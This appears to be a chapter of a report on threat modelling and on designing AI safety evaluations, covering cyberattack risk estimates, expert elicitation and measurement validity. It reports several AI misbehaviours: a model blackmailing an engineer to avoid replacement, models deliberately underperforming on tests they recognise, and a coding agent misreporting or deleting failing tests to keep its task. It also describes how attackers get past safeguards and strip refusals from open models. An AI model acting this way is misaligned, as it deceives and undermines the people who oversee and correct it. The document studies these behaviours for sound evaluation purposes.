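A new AI model can make several steps more likely to succeed at once, because a model that is better at one kind of hacking is usually better at others. Suppose a new model raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.7 for the break-in, from 0.1 to 0.2 for the account takeover and from 0.6 to 0.8 for disabling the backups. The whole path would then succeed 8.1% of the time. Evaluators who tested only the bottleneck, the account takeover, would have predicted 4.3%.

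The answer also changes if the group has a second route. Suppose it could buy an administrator's stolen login, and that an attack using the login succeeds 3% of the time. If the group can try both routes on the same company, and success by one doesn't depend on success by the other, its chance is 1 − (1 − 0.0216) × (1 − 0.03), or about 5.1%. If it has time for only one route, it will buy the login, and a model that raises the hacking route's chance of success to 2.4% makes no difference because the login is still the better option.

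Finally, the group has to get the model to help. Suppose a model would raise a group's chance of success from 2.16% to 8.64%, but only half of the groups get past its safeguards. The others fall back on their old methods, so the average chance across all groups is 5.4%. SaferAI left this factor out and assumed that attackers have full access, reasoning that determined people can currently get around most safeguards. That makes its estimates closer to a worst case.

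### How Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks

The probabilities in the example are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) measured cost instead in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They worked at Google DeepMind and could use records that few outsiders have. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving more than 20 countries. The researchers also had detailed reconstructions of real breaches from Mandiant, Google's security firm.

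They chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI:

- **Phishing:** tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.
- **Malware:** harmful software, including ransomware.
- **Denial of service:** flooding a website or network with traffic until it fails.
- **Man-in-the-middle:** secretly intercepting the traffic between two parties.
- **SQL injection:** slipping database commands into a website's input fields.
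- **Cross-site scripting:** planting harmful scripts in web pages that other people visit.
- **Zero-day attacks:** exploiting flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

They divided each attack into seven phases. The phases begin with reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies the target, and weaponization, in which the attacker prepares the harmful program or the bait. They end with "actions on objectives", such as stealing the data. To check where the bottlenecks were, the researchers ran a survey:

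1. They selected 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach.
2. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take, in days of work and in money, to repeat each phase. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI.
3. A second expert reviewed or independently estimated each case, and the experts could then revise their figures.
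4. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year. They counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%.

The 10% threshold for calling a phase a bottleneck is low. If an attack's cost were spread evenly, each of the seven phases would account for about 14% of it, and all of them would be bottlenecks. Some of the averages also depend heavily on a single case. The "actions on objectives" phase cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

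The most costly steps are also not always the ones where attackers fail most often. In the ransomware example, trying to take over an administrator's account might take only an afternoon but fail nine times out of ten, so an evaluator who went by cost could miss it. Cost is a better guide to who can afford an attack and how often they can repeat it. The survey also describes a skilled professional, and a beginner might get stuck at a different step.

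For the tests themselves, the researchers took 50 challenges from Irregular. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Irregular had never published them, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash up to 30 commands per challenge, and it solved 11 of the 50:

| Difficulty | Solved |
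|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

The model did best at operational security, which includes evading detection (40%), and at developing malware (30%). It did much worse at gathering information (11%) and exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also found that existing tests focused on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected evasion, where this model did better.

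The framework was meant to produce a "cost differential score" for how much a model reduces the resources an attack takes. The paper gives solve rates and a heat map of possible savings but no such score, so a reader can't tell how many working days Gemini would have saved the attacker.

The score of 11 out of 50 also doesn't show what current models can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, now dated, already found performance in some areas doubling every eight months. Exploiting vulnerabilities was Gemini's weakest skill. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as superhumanly good at discovering vulnerabilities. His judgement can't be converted into a score out of 50, but it suggests that the old bottlenecks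 need checking again, because when a model makes one step easy, another step becomes the bottleneck.

### Joining expert estimates to test scores

SaferAI's approach goes further than finding bottlenecks and tries to put a figure on the harm. For each scenario it estimates

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

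In the invented example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year. Each attempt has a 2.16% chance of success, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $10.8 million a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method, and SaferAI's cyber report applies it to the nine scenarios.

The analysts first estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI, using crime statistics, security companies' data and case studies. They then divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims. To connect these steps to a benchmark, they arrange its tasks in order of difficulty and ask experts how likely an attacker is to succeed at a given step if a model can solve tasks up to a particular one.

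For a ransomware attack on a small business, each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached did this, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then revised their answers.

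A computer then combines the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to estimate the harm. Repeating this many times shows how widely the estimates vary. Each run uses only one expert's ranges because an expert's answers may be related. For example, someone who expects AI to help with break-ins may also expect it to attract more attackers.

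With the best AI of October 2025, estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. In some of these, AI mostly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mostly increased their chance of success or the damage they did.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts what would happen if the AI capability to create worms, programs that spread from one computer to the next, became widely available. Under that assumption, the experts' median estimate of the chance that some worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 about tripled. Their estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small and the uncertainty high, but a company could use a result like this to decide whether the capability is worth testing for.

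Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with their own proposal, which uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each item's probability depends on the items that feed into it. The diagram includes defences, so an analyst can estimate how a new security measure would change the risk. But the number of probabilities to estimate can grow exponentially as the diagram becomes more complex.

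### How far to trust the numbers

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact figures, with good reason. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert looked over the results for implausible values.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Modest errors grow when the factors are multiplied, so if all four factors in the formula are twice as high as they should be, the estimate of harm is 16 times too high.

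We can't tell which group was right, because nobody has data linking benchmark scores to the success of real attacks at each step. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models are almost as accurate as human crowds at forecasting events whose outcomes later become known. That is encouraging, but the outcomes here may never be known. The human experts weren't obviously reliable either. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower.

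Two scenarios show that even the estimated direction of AI's effect on harm can be wrong. SaferAI's models indicated that the AI of October 2025 would reduce the harm from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, and small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large decrease in estimated harm. SaferAI also noticed a statistical cause. The baseline ranges had long tails of very high values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower ranges, which lowered the average.

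The espionage result looks even less convincing beside Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes a group, apparently connected to Russian intelligence, that used Claude at every stage of its operations between December 2025 and August 2026. The group may have had better models than those SaferAI considered, and it may be less capable than the top-level actors in SaferAI's scenario, but it evidently did not find AI a hindrance.

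SaferAI had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people), so it estimated even those steps from benchmarks of security puzzles and software flaws. Its models also leave out new defences that people might adopt in response. Still, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites evidence that the chance of a successful cyberattack rises fairly regularly with a model's capability, whereas the evidence for biological weapons is uneven.

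The numbers are most useful for locating disagreements. If two experts' totals differ tenfold, they can compare their estimates for each factor and may find that they disagree only about how many new attackers will appear. Evaluators can then look for evidence on that point. The present estimates are too unreliable for comparing whole scenarios or setting a limit on acceptable harm.

### Where the evidence comes from

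Past incidents are the natural source for the baseline, since they show which attacks people carry out and what damage those attacks do. They are less informative about how often a step fails, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and companies often keep quiet about successful attacks to protect their reputations. Incident records also tend to omit whether the attacker used AI.

As criminals adopt AI, the baseline of attackers who work without it becomes harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect that the only way to measure uplift may eventually be to recruit participants and have some of them work without a model.

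Developers' misuse reports can partly show how harm would come about, because a developer sees what people ask its model to do. Anthropic's September report covers cases from seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. In one case, a Russian-linked group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, modify and rebuild it until they no longer did. A threat model that treats "get past the antivirus software" as a single attempt with a fixed chance of failure would be wrong for this group, because it can keep trying with little effort.

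Another case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money. One member's automated system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. In another attack, the attackers went from a single key stolen from a developer to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of added risk in any of SaferAI's models, partly because the simulated experts thought that infrastructure and the police would limit attempts. The ShinyHunters case is a reason to re-examine that assumption.

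Frequencies estimated from such reports would be misleading. Anthropic says it reports the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". A broader dataset covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of those accounts used AI for offensive tooling such as malware.

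This is good evidence that attackers want help with malware, but it doesn't mean that two-thirds of all AI-assisted attackers do, because the dataset contains only people who used Claude and got caught. The data also doesn't show how many of them could have written the malware anyway. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparison group of the same criminals working without Claude.

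**Expert elicitation**, the structured questioning that SaferAI used, can address things nobody has observed yet, such as the effect of next year's models. It is slow and expensive, and experts struggle to give sensible numbers when they have no data to start from. The results can also depend on exactly what the experts are estimating. For biological attacks, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist rises from 0.1% to 0.6% with better AI. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put the probability of any human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5%.

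Scenario exercises start from the harm and work backwards. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" of a major terrorist attack made possible by AI. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask how it came about. Casper, a co-author, describes the study in the Harvard Gazette interview. The team defined the event as terrorism that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

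The exercise is most useful for working out how an attacker would get access to a model. Casper expects such an attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The attacker would have to trick a commercial model into helping, but could train the refusals out of an open-weight model for hundreds or a few thousand dollars, or download a version from which someone else has already removed them. Casper says a search on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, turns up about 15,000 such versions.

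He also estimates that open models stay about six months behind the best closed ones. A threat model for a closed release should therefore include the date when open models are expected to catch up. If an open model has the same capabilities six months after the release, even perfect safeguards on the closed model will have given defenders only those six months to prepare.

Casper thinks there are credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now", but he says it is hard to date any particular event. A pre-mortem can't resolve this uncertainty, because its participants start by assuming that the attack happens. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* cautions that claims in this area often rest on speculative worst cases rather than demonstrated use, and it expects the effect of extremists' use of AI to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. An evaluator can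 reasonably take a path to harm from a scenario exercise and test whether a model makes its steps easier, but needs other evidence to estimate the probability that anyone will try it.

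## Defining the property to measure and why it bears on safety

In the previous section's ransomware scenario, nine out of ten attempts fail when the criminals try to take over an administrator's account. An evaluator who wants to know whether a language model would change this still has to decide what to measure. The model might be able to take over the account by itself, it might only be able to coach the criminals, or it might refuse to help.

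### Matching the property to the question

The table shows how a question about one step of the scenario leads to a property and then to a test. *Safeguard strength* is how well the protections around a capability resist someone trying to get past them. The results in the table are invented.

| Question | Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model take over the account? | Capability | Evaluators switch off the safeguards, give the model hacking tools and let it attack a practice network | It succeeds in 60% of runs |
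| Would this group do better with the model? | Uplift | People with the group's skills attempt the takeover, some with the model and some with a search engine | 40% succeed with the model, 10% without |
| Would the protections hold? | Safeguard strength | Testers with the group's skills and budget try to make the public version help | Half of them get past the safeguards |
| Would the model do this without anyone asking? | Propensity | The model does routine IT work on a network where someone has left an administrator's password in a file | It uses the password without permission in 2 of 1,000 runs |

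None of these results follows from the others. The group succeeds less often than the model alone, perhaps because its members misread the instructions or give up early. A model that always failed at the takeover could still provide a lot of uplift by explaining the one error message that stops most beginners.

An evaluator can combine the uplift and safeguard results as in the previous section, which gives the groups an average success chance of 25% at this step (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%). This calculation leaves out the propensity result because the criminals are asking for the attack. Propensity belongs to a different threat model, in which the language model itself is the actor.

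Propensity and safeguard strength are easy to confuse because a trained refusal involves both. How often a model refuses a plain request is a propensity, while how long it keeps refusing someone who is trying to get around the refusal is part of safeguard strength. Safeguards can also differ between two versions of one model. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A capability result obtained without safeguards therefore applies to both, but a safeguard result for Fable is weak evidence about Mythos.

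### When one property is reported as another

OpenAI has claimed that its models do not meaningfully help novices create biological threats, which is a claim about uplift. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* points out that OpenAI supported this claim for o3 with four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, which the model took alone. OpenAI said that one of these tests was close to saturation, and on the others o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI did not explain how these scores supported its conclusion about novices, or which scores would have changed that conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a similar complaint about Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

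The complaint is fair, but the high scores don't prove that o3 would have helped novices either. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) gives an example from her own field, biochemistry. A model's ability to spot errors inserted into published laboratory protocols doesn't show that it can help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment. The user may not know which details matter, or may describe them wrongly. A later section covers a study of mass-casualty planning in which the verdict depended on which such property was measured.

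Even when evaluators test uplift directly, they have to specify what improves. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 from an exercise in which teams worked on biological scenarios with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model apparently saved teams a lot of time producing plans that would probably not work. This result is worrying if lack of time stops real attackers, but fairly reassuring if they fail because their plans are bad.

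Propensity figures are easy to misread when people quote them without the test conditions. The Decoder's article *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes a test in which the model found hints in emails that a newer model might replace it. In 84% of runs, it threatened to leak an engineer's private information. That rate is for one constructed situation. If a similar situation arose in one of every million real sessions, and the model behaved as it did in the test, we would expect 0.84 cases of blackmail per million sessions.

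The same article reports that Opus 4 multiplied participants' success rate by 2.5 in a test of planning tasks related to biological weapons. Nobody could have predicted either this figure or the blackmail rate from the other. Readers also need the baseline success rate to interpret the factor of 2.5, since it could mean a rise from 4% to 10% or from 40% to 100%.

A low capability score can result from a propensity. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that a model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose, for example to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. Suppose a model could take over the account in 60% of runs but deliberately fails in two-thirds of those. It scores 20%, and the evaluators greatly underestimate how dangerous it is. Evaluators therefore need some evidence that a model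 was trying before they claim that it lacks a capability.

### Four steps to a definition

Once evaluators have chosen the kind of property, they have to define it closely enough that two people reading the same record of a run would agree on whether the behaviour occurred. They can do this in four steps:

1. **Name the behaviour.** It should be something an observer could find in the record. "Is untrustworthy" is too vague, but "reports that a task is finished when it isn't" would do.
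2. **State the conditions.** These include what the model can see, which tools it has, who is asking, and what it has been told will happen next.
3. **List what counts and what does not.** The most useful entries are the awkward cases, because graders will disagree about them later.
4. **Write a sentence linking the behaviour to a step on the path to harm.** If nobody can write a plausible one, the evaluators have either chosen the wrong property or don't yet have a threat model.

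In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recommend much the same for benchmarks in general. They ask for a precise operational definition, a statement of what it covers and excludes, and separate measurements of any components. Safety evaluations also need the sentence linking the property to safety, since a benchmark can measure a property well even if that property isn't dangerous.

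### Working through "deception"

People use the word "deception" for several behaviours that call for different responses. Suppose a coding agent changes a company's software and reports that all the automated tests passed, when in fact some failed. It could have done one of the following:

- **Made a false statement.** The test program crashed before it displayed any results, and the agent assumed that all was well.
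- **Made a false statement it had reason to know was false.** The log in front of the agent listed three failures.
- **Made a false statement to gain something.** The log listed three failures, and the agent's instructions said that a human would take over the task if any test failed. By lying, the agent kept the task.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI reported hallucination (roughly, making confident false statements) separately from scheming. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines scheming as AI models "covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals". This is narrower than lying to gain something, because a model that lies to a customer to close a sale, as its developer intended, is deceiving someone but not scheming.

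The phrase "reason to know" lets evaluators avoid arguing about what a model believes. They can check whether the log was in the model's context. They can also give the same log to a fresh copy of the model and ask how many tests failed. If the copy overlooks the failures 3% of the time, misreading could account for about three false reports in every 100 runs.

For a threat model in which harmful or faulty code gets past human review, the definition might read as follows:

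| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent leads its user to believe that all the tests passed when the log shows at least one failure |
| Conditions | The agent has the full log, the user reads only its summary, and its instructions say that a human will take over if a test fails |
| Counts | "Everything works"; deleting the failing tests and then truthfully reporting that the rest passed |
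| Does not count | Reports made without a log; a false report that the user asked for as an example; an open refusal to discuss the results |
| Link to harm | A reviewer who relies on the summary will approve code that an honest report would have stopped |

A strict definition of lying would exclude the deleted tests because every word of the report is true, but the threat model is a reason to include them, since the reviewer approves the bad code either way. The linking sentence would be false at a company whose systems rerun every test and block any change that fails. The evaluators would then have to look for something else that the agent could conceal.

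Suppose the evaluators run the agent 300 times, with some tests failing every time:

| Condition | Runs | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| No log | 100 | 20 |
| Log shows failures, nothing at stake | 100 | 4 |
| Log shows failures, human will take over | 100 | 15 |

Combining these results to say that the agent deceives its users 13% of the time (39 of 300) wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. The 20 false reports without a log look like carelessness, which the developer might fix by having the agent check that it received results. The evidence of lying for gain is the difference between 4% and 15%. With so few runs, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percentage points. The evaluators should also try an equally long instruction with nothing at stake, in case the extra text confuses the agent.

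Other threat models need the broadest definition. If a patient asks how much of a drug to take and the model gives ten times the right dose, the patient is in the same danger whether the model lied or made a mistake. An evaluation for that harm should count every false statement about doses and needn't examine motives.

### Construct validity

The agent's score on this test would have construct validity to the extent that it measures deception of reviewers and nothing else. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues describe several ways to check it, which would apply to the coding agent like this:

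- **Content validity:** the tasks cover all the important forms of the behaviour. A test that involves only failed software tests leaves out lies about deleted data or missed instructions.
- **Ecological validity:** the test resembles the real setting, for example in the length of the task and the way the reviewer reads the report.
- **Predictive validity:** agents that lie more in the test also lie more in later use.
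- **Convergent validity:** the scores agree with those of other tests for the same behaviour.
- **Discriminant validity:** the scores do not simply follow those of tests for something else, such as the ability to read a log.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to examine 56 AI benchmarks. In an earlier Oxford-led project, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks by reading how their creators described and justified them. To select these benchmarks, they searched 46,114 articles from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts examine the remaining articles by hand.

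Of the benchmarks reviewed, 78.2% defined what they measured. Only 52.2% of those definitions were widely agreed, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had an agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522). The reviewers found that alignment benchmarks often had contested targets, such as "harmlessness". In 61.2% of cases the target combined several abilities, which makes a single score harder to interpret.

Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers seem to have been generous in counting them, since they accepted even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers also found that 27.0% chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain. Their example is AIME, a mathematics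 exam taken without a calculator, which uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate, despite their decimals. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers published benchmarks up to 2024, so it doesn't measure how good companies' internal safety tests are today. It does show that evaluators should check what a published benchmark measures before relying on its name.

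### A score rests on a theory of capability

Even with a good definition and good questions, someone has to decide how to turn the answers into a statement about the model. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every such statement is an inference and depends on a theory of what it means to be capable. Most evaluations use the simplest theory without mentioning it. In classical test theory, an observed score φ is the sum of a true score θ and a random error ε:

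φ = θ + ε

If the errors average zero and don't depend on the true score, an evaluator can treat the average result over all the questions as the model's capability.

Other measurement theories lead to different conclusions from the same answers. In item response theory, which many standardised exams use, the probability of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and on features of the question, such as its difficulty. Two models with the same number of correct answers can then receive different ability estimates, because some questions distinguish strong from weak models better than others.

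A third approach, the cognitive diagnostic model, treats capability as a set of separate skills and specifies which ones each task needs. This resembles a path to harm, whose steps can require different skills. Suppose half of the questions in a cyber test concern breaking into a computer and half concern taking over the administrator's account. Model A gets all of the break-in questions right and none of the others, while Model B gets half of each right. Both score 50%, so the average doesn't show which steps each model can do, which is the difference that matters most to the threat model. On a path that requires both steps, Model A working alone never succeeds, while Model B succeeds 25% of the time if the steps are independent. But a criminal who can already take over accounts would prefer Model A.

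Cognitive diagnostic models also allow for lucky guesses. Batalis asks her readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the first question will get the second right by elimination. Suppose a language model scores 70% on four-option questions and picks at random whenever it hasn't learned the answer. If it has learned a share k of the answers, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.7, so k is 60%. If it can eliminate wrong options as easily as Batalis's readers can, k may be far lower.

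Jo and Wilson object to borrowing these theories unchanged mainly because language models don't make random errors in the way people are supposed to. Their performance shifts systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding conversation. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, so the shifts don't necessarily cancel out. If a model would solve a task 60% of the time across all natural wordings but only 30% of the time with the one on the test, a thousand repetitions of the test will give a very precise estimate of the 30% rather than move the result closer to 60%.

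The average success rate across wordings may be the wrong measure for misuse. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time with nine wordings and 90% of the time with a tenth. The average is 18%, but an attacker who finds the tenth wording will keep using it. To assess the risk from a determined attacker, an evaluator should therefore estimate the success rate with the best available wording. There is good reason to use the average when the concern is accidents among ordinary users.

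### Anthropic's guidance and the problem with refusals

*Building strong safety evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, defines a safety evaluation more narrowly, as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Such an evaluation measures whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. The definition excludes tests of specific capabilities, but covers both users who want something harmful and users whose innocent requests carry a high risk, such as a question about the dose of a drug.

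The definition fits the decisions Anthropic uses these tests to make, such as whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to add, and what to work on in the next round of safety training. A developer can't tell from a biology score whether the model gave its knowledge to a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. The developer has to look at how the model responded to a particular person's request.

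Counting refusals is a poor way to measure this propensity in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, a model could score well on a refusal test by declining every such conversation, while offering no support and directing nobody to human help. Anthropic counts declining to engage with a user in crisis as a failure in itself.

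Refusals are also not the main failure of current models. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often don't refer users to help. For the study, Scale AI had 19 licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors write 718 realistic dialogues, and tested 25 models. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* reports that in about 35% of the dialogues, the models recognised the distress but offered no useful resources, such as a crisis line. They often replied with sympathy alone, and did worse in long conversations.

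These models had the capability to recognise a crisis but lacked the propensity to act on it, so a test of either refusals or recognition would have missed the failure. The rate at which models refer users to help is a better measure, but its link to harm still needs evidence. A representative of Crisis Text Line, a text-message support charity, said that people have already contacted the service after hearing of it from a chatbot, but that questions remain about how effective such recommendations are.

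Evaluators also need people who can judge the responses. In its criteria for wellbeing evaluations, Anthropic asks for clinical experts to help with design and validation, particularly for cases on the border between pass and fail.

Anthropic recommends counting needless refusals as well as harmful answers, since a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything. Such a model would have come first in Scale AI's older *Adversarial Robustness* ranking, which the company retired in January 2025. That ranking was based on the number of violations each model committed on 1,000 prompts designed to trigger harmful responses.

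Suppose two models each receive the same 1,000 requests about computer security, 50 of them from criminals. Model A refuses 48 of the criminals and 285 of the other 950 people, while Model B refuses 45 criminals and 19 other people. Model A would score higher on a test that used only the harmful requests, with 96% refused against 90%. But it stops three more criminals by turning away 266 more people with legitimate requests, some of whom are trying to fix the flaws that criminals exploit. Model B is probably safer if each criminal could at most deface a website, but Model A might be safer if one of them could shut down a hospital.

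Anthropic says that a flat refusal is seldom the right response in biology and cybersecurity. It wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that would make harm easier. This makes scoring harder, because graders have to judge how much a partial answer helped. The next section covers this problem.

Other organisations also use "safety evaluation" for capability tests. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* includes questions about whether a model makes a malicious actor more likely to succeed and whether that actor can get past the model's protections. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the "safety evaluations" include tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and alignment. Business Standard notes that Google's Gemini documentation reports content safety and advanced capabilities separately.

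The broader meaning of "safety evaluation", which includes testing capability, is more useful for threat modelling. A model that could design a weapon but always refuses would pass a propensity test, yet still be dangerous if someone stole it and trained the refusals away. When a company announces that a model passed its safety evaluations, readers have to find out whether those evaluations tested capability.

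### Do safety scores only track general capability?

A model's safety score can rise just because the model has become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested for this by comparing safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and training compute. The paper warned that companies could present general capability gains as progress in safety, and proposed that safety research pursue goals that are empirically separable from those gains.

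For example, suppose a more capable version of the coding agent makes only 5 false reports without a log, down from 20, but still makes 4 when nothing is at stake and 15 when a human would take over. Its total falls from 39 to 24, and its pooled "honesty" score rises from 87% to 92%. The improvement is real, but the agent lies to keep its task as often as before.

A high correlation has other possible explanations. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers may also have given them more safety training, so the two scores could rise together even if neither causes the other. Some safety tests should also correlate with general capability. A test of dangerous capabilities should, because more capable models are often more dangerous. And if more capable models give fewer wrong drug doses, patients benefit even if nobody worked specifically on safety. So although the proposed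 rule of separability is a good way to decide which research deserves credit, it is a poor way to decide which harms to measure.

Later evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond correlation with capability. A program with no judgement beat several real models on the R-Judge score from the first section, so that score was a poor measure of capability as well as safety. In Scale AI's results, models that were good at recognising distress still often failed to refer people to help, so general progress evidently doesn't produce every safe behaviour.

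Models may also have become good at recognising tests. Kumari reports that some Anthropic models noticed they were being tested and changed their behaviour, and that the company thinks this may happen more consistently than researchers believe. If more capable models notice more often, and behave better when they do, their safety scores will rise with capability even if their behaviour in real use stays the same.

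Training can have a similar effect. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many versions of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide the training. If a developer keeps training a model until it passes most of the tests, passing them is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

Training a model on the tests makes a pass weaker evidence of alignment, and how much weaker depends on how many misaligned models the tests still catch. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that assessments before release can reduce concern only if they reliably detect misalignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that every aligned model passes. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1% (0.01 / 0.91). If training on the tests has reduced the detection rate to 30%, a pass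 lowers the chance only to about 7% (0.07 / 0.97). A developer can preserve some of the tests' value by keeping a few out of training and running them only on the finished model.

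## Designing tasks that stand in for the harmful act

Evaluators use a proxy task, such as an attack on a practice network, in place of the harmful act, so they have to infer from the result what would happen in a real attack. A success supports a different kind of inference than a failure does.

### What success and failure show

A model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if being able to do the task is *necessary* for the harmful act, meaning that nobody could carry out the act without that ability. A model's success is alarming only to the extent that the ability is *sufficient*, meaning that anyone who has it could carry out the act. Many tasks meet only one of these conditions. For example, being able to write a simple program is necessary for writing new ransomware, but it isn't sufficient, because most people who can write a simple program couldn't write ransomware.

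Suppose evaluators build a practice network where the only way to take over the administrator's account is to exploit a flaw in the operating system. The model fails every time, and the evaluators conclude that it couldn't help the criminals. At a real company, it might instead write a convincing message asking the IT help desk to reset the administrator's password. The harm didn't require success on the task, so the failures gave false reassurance.

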